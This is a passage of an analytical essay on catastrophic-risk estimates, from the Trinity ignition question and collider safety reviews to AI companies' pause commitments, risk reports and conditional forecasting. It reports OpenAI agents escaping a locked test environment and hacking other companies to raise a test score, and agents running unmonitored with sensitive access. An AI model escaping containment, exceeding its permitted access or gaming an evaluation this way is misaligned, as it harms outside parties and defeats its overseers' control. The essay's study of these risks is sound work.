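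The argument was strong and its conclusion was correct, but the paper still called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, physicists there later built a machine to measure the nitrogen reaction for the hydrogen bomb programme and found that it was far too weak to ignite the atmosphere. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for the first test.

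### Compton's three in a million

The best-known estimate of the Trinity test's risk may never have existed. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) summarises her account as saying that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, but the calculated figure was slightly lower. Some later accounts, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

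With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, agrees that nothing in LA-602 could have produced the figure. But he notes that Compton apparently never corrected the story, and infers that Compton probably did give the figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number, which Bethe considered far too large.

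If Compton did set a limit, he at least decided in advance what would make him stop. But Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, and that the question troubled Compton for years. Compton apparently couldn't check the estimate, and the people who made it don't seem to have used a limit.

Bethe's claim that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" is true of the air itself, which either can or can't sustain the reaction, but the physicists could still have been wrong about which. Time reported that soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which leaves more room for error than "impossible" does.

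### The chance that the argument is wrong

How much room for error to leave is the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen although the argument is sound, with probability P(A) × P(X | A), where P(X | A) is the chance of X if A is true. Or it can happen because the argument is flawed, with probability P(not A) × P(X | not A). These possibilities exclude each other and cover every case, so the total risk is their sum:

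P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is right.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Imagine a billion acts, each with a report like this. About 999 million reports are sound, and the acts they cover lead to roughly one catastrophe. The other million are flawed, and the acts they cover lead to about 1,000. The overall risk is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

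The answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues have no such evidence for the number in the left-hand column, and they admit that people have very little idea what it should be.

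Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, so someone could object that this reasoning forbids everything. One reply is that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The formula matters when someone has proposed a mechanism and an expert has dismissed it as extremely improbable. It makes hardly any difference to a p(doom) of 10%, because a one in a thousand chance of error would barely change that estimate.

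Nuclear physicists did later make a large error. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over nearby islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers wrongly expected lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, to contribute nothing to the yield. Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false.

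Ord notes that the Bravo physicists had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than the group in 1942. He therefore doubts that the chance of a major error before Trinity was below 1%, the level he thinks people should have demanded. But the Bravo prediction was a best guess, which can easily be off by a factor of two or three, while LA-602 used assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. An error as large as Bravo's could have overturned LA-602's conclusion only at temperatures far higher than any bomb then planned could reach.

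### Colliders and cosmic rays

A particle collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to open its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers and magazines began to ask whether it could destroy the Earth. People feared three things:

- Space itself might not be in its most stable state. A violent collision could then create a bubble of a more stable kind of space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
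- The collider might produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself.
- It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

Wit Busza and colleagues reviewed these dangers for Brookhaven. Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz wrote another review at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Both groups concentrated on strangelets and relied partly on evidence from cosmic rays. These particles from space constantly strike the Moon, the Earth and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon has survived an enormous number of these collisions, which is evidence that collider experiments are safe.

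The comparison is inexact because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving very fast and may do little before it breaks up or escapes, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest, with plenty of time to react. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so Dar and colleagues could calculate a limit on how often dangerous strangelets form. From this they put the risk at two in a billion at most for each year that RHIC ran.

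Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to limit.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap in its safety case. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, even if most planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected ceiling was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the gap had not hidden a large risk, but RHIC's reviewers had still missed a flaw in the argument.

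CERN published safety reviews of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and 2008. By then most of the worry was about black holes. Physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had seen one do so, and some hoped to use the collider to test that prediction. So in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a safety case that didn't depend on evaporation alone.

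They first showed that several different theories predict that black holes would decay rapidly. If all of those theories are wrong, black holes made from charged particles should keep their charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and we would already know whether they are dangerous. Only stable black holes that had somehow lost their charge could pass through the Earth and leave no evidence.

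Observations of white dwarfs address that last possibility. These burnt-out stars have roughly the mass of the Sun in a volume the size of the Earth, so they are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would also destroy white dwarfs quickly, but astronomers see many white dwarfs that are far too old for that to be happening. Any stable black hole must therefore grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first.

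Three arguments give much better protection than one. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. The real arguments aren't fully independent, because a mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

Ord and colleagues praised the paper but didn't think it should settle the matter. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had made a case for a figure that low. Many physicists would probably put the chance lower, since a mistake in a paper doesn't make dangerous black holes any more likely, but the formula shows that this is the estimate they would have to defend.

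Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small can only describe the risk if the physics is right, and the chance that the physics is wrong must be vastly larger.

### Who chose the acceptable risk

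Kent objected to the RHIC reviews for a different reason. Both groups had claimed that the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough by itself, and he thought this was clearly wrong once one multiplied their upper limits on the risk by the roughly 6 billion people then alive. He didn't dispute the theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets harmless.

| Ceiling on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
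|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main figure | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. But anyone who relies only on such a limit should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were exactly that high. Kent doubted that any politician would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

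Some of the original reassurances were mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but at their own upper limit of two in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error".

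Kent guesses that such careful physicists wrote this because the Moon's survival sounds overwhelmingly reassuring when the risk considered is near-certain disaster. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of having none. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

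After Kent objected, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases, refined their calculation and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They now relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again.

Kent's own standard was far stricter. British rules for nuclear waste capped the chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million per year. Lowering that cap in proportion to the number of deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for an accident that kills everyone, and counting future generations would lower it much further. People at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed another standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in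 a billion per year. That permits a million times as much risk as Kent's limit.

The strict standard ignores what the experiments might achieve, as Kent partly concedes, and it might block a lot of harmless research. Physics can't determine which standard is right. Kent's main objection was that the physicists and administrators running the experiments had made this choice themselves. He wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the result.

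### What a higher number would have done

The people in charge did not receive a frightening estimate in any of these cases, so the cases don't show how they would have reacted to one. Compton's remark about the Nazis suggests that a large risk would have stopped him. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would have been a harder decision. Project leaders might have ordered more experiments, since there were three years between Teller's question and Trinity, but the project was also in a hurry and had cost nearly $2 billion.

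The German leadership had even less reassurance. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but sometimes joked about it. According to Nautilus, Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

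The experiments at RHIC continued after the reviewers withdrew part of their case. This is some evidence that the approval didn't depend closely on the numbers, but Busza and colleagues still thought the theoretical arguments were decisive. A real increase in the estimated risk might have had more effect.

The assessors were also close to the projects they assessed. Before Trinity, wartime secrecy prevented outside review. Teller raised the worry, then helped write the report that dismissed it. Konopinski had attended the Berkeley meeting and had earlier held a fellowship under Bethe, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Brookhaven commissioned its own review, and Mangano worked at CERN. None of this makes their conclusions wrong, and few outsiders would have understood the physics well enough to check it.

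But the collider physicists published their work, so outsiders could find its mistakes, as Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom did, whereas LA-602 stayed secret until 1973. Ord and Kent recommend appointing people to argue that the danger is real. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent explains that researchers usually ignore a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being true, which is sensible when a mistake would waste a year, but not when it could end the world.

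### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Tegmark, who now campaigns on AI safety, called on AI companies to make a calculation like the one made before the Trinity test. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He put it at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that he expects similar estimates from several companies to create the political will for global safety rules.

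The name is a little unfortunate, since Compton's figure probably didn't come from a calculation. The Trinity physicists could also rely on well-understood physical laws, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI risk has no comparable theory. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) partly answers this objection by pointing out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that managers often have to rely on rough expert judgements. It adds that the usual objection to letting tiny probabilities dictate policy doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

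Kent's criticism also applies to Tegmark's proposal. A company that estimates the risk of its own system has a large stake in the answer, and nobody can use its estimate to decide whether to stop without a limit on acceptable risk. If companies set that limit after they see their estimates, they can always choose one that lets them continue.

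## What AI developers say about the risk and what they do

Some leaders of AI companies warned about catastrophe before they had built anything dangerous. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", someone other than Google should do it first. In December they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

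OpenAI's founders also described a goal that didn't require winning. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues that the company should stay under nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure it goes well.

Anthropic develops AI despite considering it dangerous, and calls this a "calculated bet" in a text written to shape the character of its model Claude. The company argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. *The Checklist*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, adds that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. The forum commenter kouteiheika, who quotes the "calculated bet" passage, replies that the real risk is that the rich and powerful will monopolise the technology.

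### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence. They wrote that stopping anyone from creating it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The Decoder reports that they also gave its potential benefits as a reason to build it.

A week later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both signed it. The signers from Anthropic included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three of his co-founders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

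The statement gave no probability and did not commit its signatories to any action. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50%. Signatories could also conclude from it either that companies should stop or that careful companies should hurry. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is one of the few figures from the head of a leading developer. It is far above the 0.28% at which the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would refuse to build AI, but that planner, unlike Amodei, has no rivals.

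In 2024 Altman's argument was about a rival foreign government. He wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose who would control AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) describes his plan for "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI". By November 2025 OpenAI was calling the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and asking whether the whole field should slow down at some point. Both companies kept releasing more capable models throughout this period.

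### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed at the time to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic had therefore set a limit before it knew how dangerous its next system would be. Kent wanted a limit set in advance for particle colliders too, but not by the people running the experiment.

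Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the removal on the grounds that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

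According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. So Anthropic gave up its promise because of a forecast about its rivals, not because one had overtaken it during a pause. In the break-even calculation, the forecast corresponds to a high q, the chance that someone else builds the system anyway.

The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

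| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
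| None of these | No promise to delay |

A company that can't check what its rivals are doing will usually be in the last row. If every developer adopted these rules and none could check on the others, they could all go ahead without breaking a promise, even if each would have been willing to wait.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

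In the company's defence, a promise it would have abandoned under pressure gave less protection than it seemed to. The new policy also added regular public risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

### One model held back, another released

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This was caution, since Anthropic gave up sales, but it was also good publicity. Epoch AI's outside review supported Anthropic's concern. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, although the model's practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

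On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. When a safeguard lets a company release a model it would otherwise have held back, the risk from the release offsets some of the safeguard's benefit, as in risk compensation. The release may still be worthwhile if the safeguard works well.

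Five days before this release, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

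### OpenAI's pause

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In the same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for the ability to arrange a pause, but not for a pause itself. The signers said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei was among them, according to The Decoder.

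OpenAI then slowed down alone, at least for a while. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later described a pause in September, which may or may not have been the same one, and said that it came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised to slow or stop when a risk was unacceptable. But he also expected models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, so he wanted mandatory national rules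 and compatible international ones.

The pause is some of the best evidence of caution by an AI company, but OpenAI had other reasons for it. Its agents had just broken into other companies' systems, which could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription in the same period because demand from existing users for its new model, Astra, was so high. If OpenAI could use the same chips for training and for customers, it would have given up less than usual by pausing training.

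### Risk reports as go-ahead assessments

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In these reports, as in the reviews before Trinity and the colliders, the people running a possibly catastrophic project decide whether it should continue. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. The board and a trust that elects some of its directors must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the idea that its systems add little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

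If other developers' systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's would raise the total to 10.5%, the company could admit that 10.5% is far too high and still go ahead because it adds only half a percentage point. But if ten companies each add half a point for the same reason, together they add 5 points. The policy does require Anthropic to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, so the report should at least describe the total honestly.

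Unlike the collider reviews, the reports weigh benefits as well as risks. This corrects a weakness in Kent's strict standard but creates a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier AI company. A company that counts its own position at the frontier as a benefit will find it hard to conclude that it should give up that position.

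The policy calls for an overall assessment of the risk but doesn't require a probability or set a numerical limit, so nobody can check whether a report's conclusion follows from a figure. Still, the August report contained some embarrassing admissions, including one that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

In November METR said that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As with the first Brookhaven review, the mistake made it easier to justify going ahead, and outsiders pointed it out, though one such error doesn't prove bias. The speed of progress also determines whether a model counts as "highly capable", and so whether the policy's strictest provisions apply.

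### November 2026

On 18 November *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers included Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving, who want to stop or pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic now has many more shareholders who would lose money if it paused.

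The statement's critics could point out that OpenAI was in the same race. The statement's answer is that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its ambitions. That is a charge of hypocrisy, and it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than companies that make fewer promises.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down too, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The escapes from OpenAI's test environment support Anthropic's claim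 about internal models, because the agents did their damage during testing.

Pachocki published the perplexity of OpenAI's models, a closely guarded measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

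On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

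Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and use tools. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Companies could also game the measure.

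Perplexity is precise, but nobody knows which value is dangerous, and groups in the threshold games cooperated badly under that kind of uncertainty.

Kaplan's charts also showed that Anthropic hadn't stopped developing new models. They included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was clearly better than the best model available to the public, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

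### Caution, racing or both

Caution has to cost the company something, so a warning alone doesn't count.

| 2026 | What happened | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unilateral pause | Racing | It kept its freedom to continue if rivals did |
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Caution | It gave up sales |
| June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | Both | It limited what users could do but sold a very capable model |
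| August–September | OpenAI pauses some training | Caution | It lost time, though perhaps less than it would have with spare chips |
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report | Both | It admitted lapses but understated the acceleration and went ahead |
| 18–19 November | Anthropic sells shares despite the critics' statement | Racing | It raised money to expand |
| 24 November | Employees of both companies say their strongest models are unsafe to release | Both | The companies were holding back models that they had gone on to build |
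| 30 November–4 December | OpenAI and Anthropic discuss shared limits | Both | They gave up secrets, but no limit binds them yet |

The two clearest examples of caution followed concrete evidence about a particular system, either of its capabilities or of its escape. None of the episodes shows a company slowing down because someone revised an estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe.

### Why they go ahead

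The simplest explanation is that these leaders sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that someone will build it anyway. Altman made the argument in a private email before he had a product to sell, which is hard to explain as advertising. But even sincere people who want to build something important have a reason to accept arguments that they should, and they may set q too high without noticing.

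Commercial interest also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman was the biggest donor to a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly AI policies, which is in tension with OpenAI's calls for regulation. But Lehane wants strict rules only for the few companies at the frontier, so OpenAI's proposals don't look like an attempt to burden small competitors.

Some critics see the warnings as marketing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to promote itself. Talk of danger can make a product sound powerful and its maker sound responsible. But it can also provoke governments to intervene, so a company that wanted only to advertise would have safer ways to do it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the US government intervened twice within about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

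Actions that hurt a company's business are much better evidence of sincerity than warnings are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or only marketing itself. If a sincere company would issue warnings with 90% probability and a marketer with 80%, a warning raises the probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If a sincere company would pause training with 30% probability and a marketer with 5%, a pause raises it from 50% to 86%. But if a chip shortage made both kinds of company 15 percentage points more likely to pause (45% and 20%), a pause would raise it only to 69%. A company can be both sincere and self-interested, but the example shows why the reasons for OpenAI's pause matter so much.

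The lack of a binding agreement best explains why companies ask for limits that they won't adopt alone. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all called in writing for regulation. If this explanation is right, companies should accept strict rules that apply equally to their rivals, even when those rules are expensive. OpenAI's record on this is mixed because of Brockman's donations. The lack of an agreement also justifies only the risks that a company can't reduce without falling behind, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic let agents run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

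Sincere belief, commercial interest and the lack of an agreement probably all contribute, and they reinforce one another. Marketing may affect how companies talk about the danger, but it does not adequately explain everything they do about it.

### What other estimates would have done

No one can observe what these companies would have done with different estimates of the risk. If Amodei had put it at 1%, he might have built the same systems with fewer precautions. At 60%, he might have quit, or he might have thought it even more important to stay ahead of careless rivals. Comparing companies doesn't help much, because they also differ in money, technology and how they expect competitors to behave.

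The closest thing to a test is a case where a company changes course after its view of AI changes. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. This looks like a higher risk estimate leading to more caution. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the hacks, the legislature had already passed the bills, and supporting a law that also binds competitors is a smaller sacrifice than stopping alone.

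Companies could make their conduct easier to judge by saying in advance what estimate of the risk would make them stop, and whether that threshold depends on their rivals. Anthropic has partly addressed the role of rivals in its policy, but neither company has given a probability at which it would stop.

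## Forecasts that depend on the choice made

A p(doom) is an unconditional estimate, so it already includes a guess about what people will do. It averages over futures with different levels of danger, such as one where every developer carries on and one where they all agree to limits. A conditional estimate gives the probability of catastrophe if a particular event happens, such as the adoption of a policy. A company that promised to stop at a certain level of risk would have to say what conditions it was assuming.

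Suppose a forecaster holds these views:

| What developers do | Chance that they do it | Chance of catastrophe if they do |
|---|---|---|
| All carry on | 83% | 21% |
| One stops alone | 11% | 19% |
| All accept verified limits | 6% | 8% |

The forecaster's p(doom) is 0.83 × 21% + 0.11 × 19% + 0.06 × 8% = 20%. The forecaster sounds like a fatalist when asked whether one developer should stop, because stopping lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points, but sounds hopeful when asked about verified limits, which would lower it by 13 points. With a loss of 1,000 units, the two actions are worth 20 and 130 units under the precaution rule, and neither calculation uses the 20% figure.

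### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose the forecaster publishes the 20% figure and it causes enough alarm to raise the chance of verified limits to 60%. The chance that one developer stops alone is now 10%, and the chance that all carry on is 30%. The overall risk falls to 13%, although the forecaster still considers each of the three situations as dangerous as before. If a hundred similar warnings had the same effect, about 13 of the disasters would happen instead of 20, and the forecaster would look like an alarmist because people had acted on the warnings.

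A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. If everyone concluded from the 20% figure that limits were hopeless, the overall risk would rise to about 20.8%. The rise is small because limits were unlikely anyway.

Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative", as *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, mentions. A forecaster can try to allow for this influence. Suppose that developers either all carry on or all accept limits, and that the chance of limits is three times whatever figure p the forecaster publishes. The published figure is then correct only if

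p = 0.21 − 0.13 × 3p,

which gives p = 15%. But 15% is accurate only because people find it alarming enough to act. A government that treated it as a reason to relax would make it wrong. It is more useful to publish 21% and 8% separately, since neither figure depends on how people respond to the forecast.

### Conditional questions and trees

The simplest way to get conditional estimates is to ask forecasters for two probabilities of the same outcome, one if some event happens and one if it doesn't. Once the organisers know whether the event happened, they score the forecast that applies and cancel the other.

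The Forecasting Research Institute developed a more elaborate method to find out which events are worth asking about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how it works:

1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people remain.
2. The expert names events that would change this estimate a lot and have at least a 10% chance of happening.
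3. The expert estimates the probability of extinction if each event happens.
4. Staff turn the events into questions with precise criteria.
5. Other forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how much it would change their own estimate of extinction.
6. Staff rank the questions by "value of information", which is how much the answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average.

Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then rated. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. On average, the answer would resolve about 6% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the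 public forecast some of the questions, in a series that runs until 2100.

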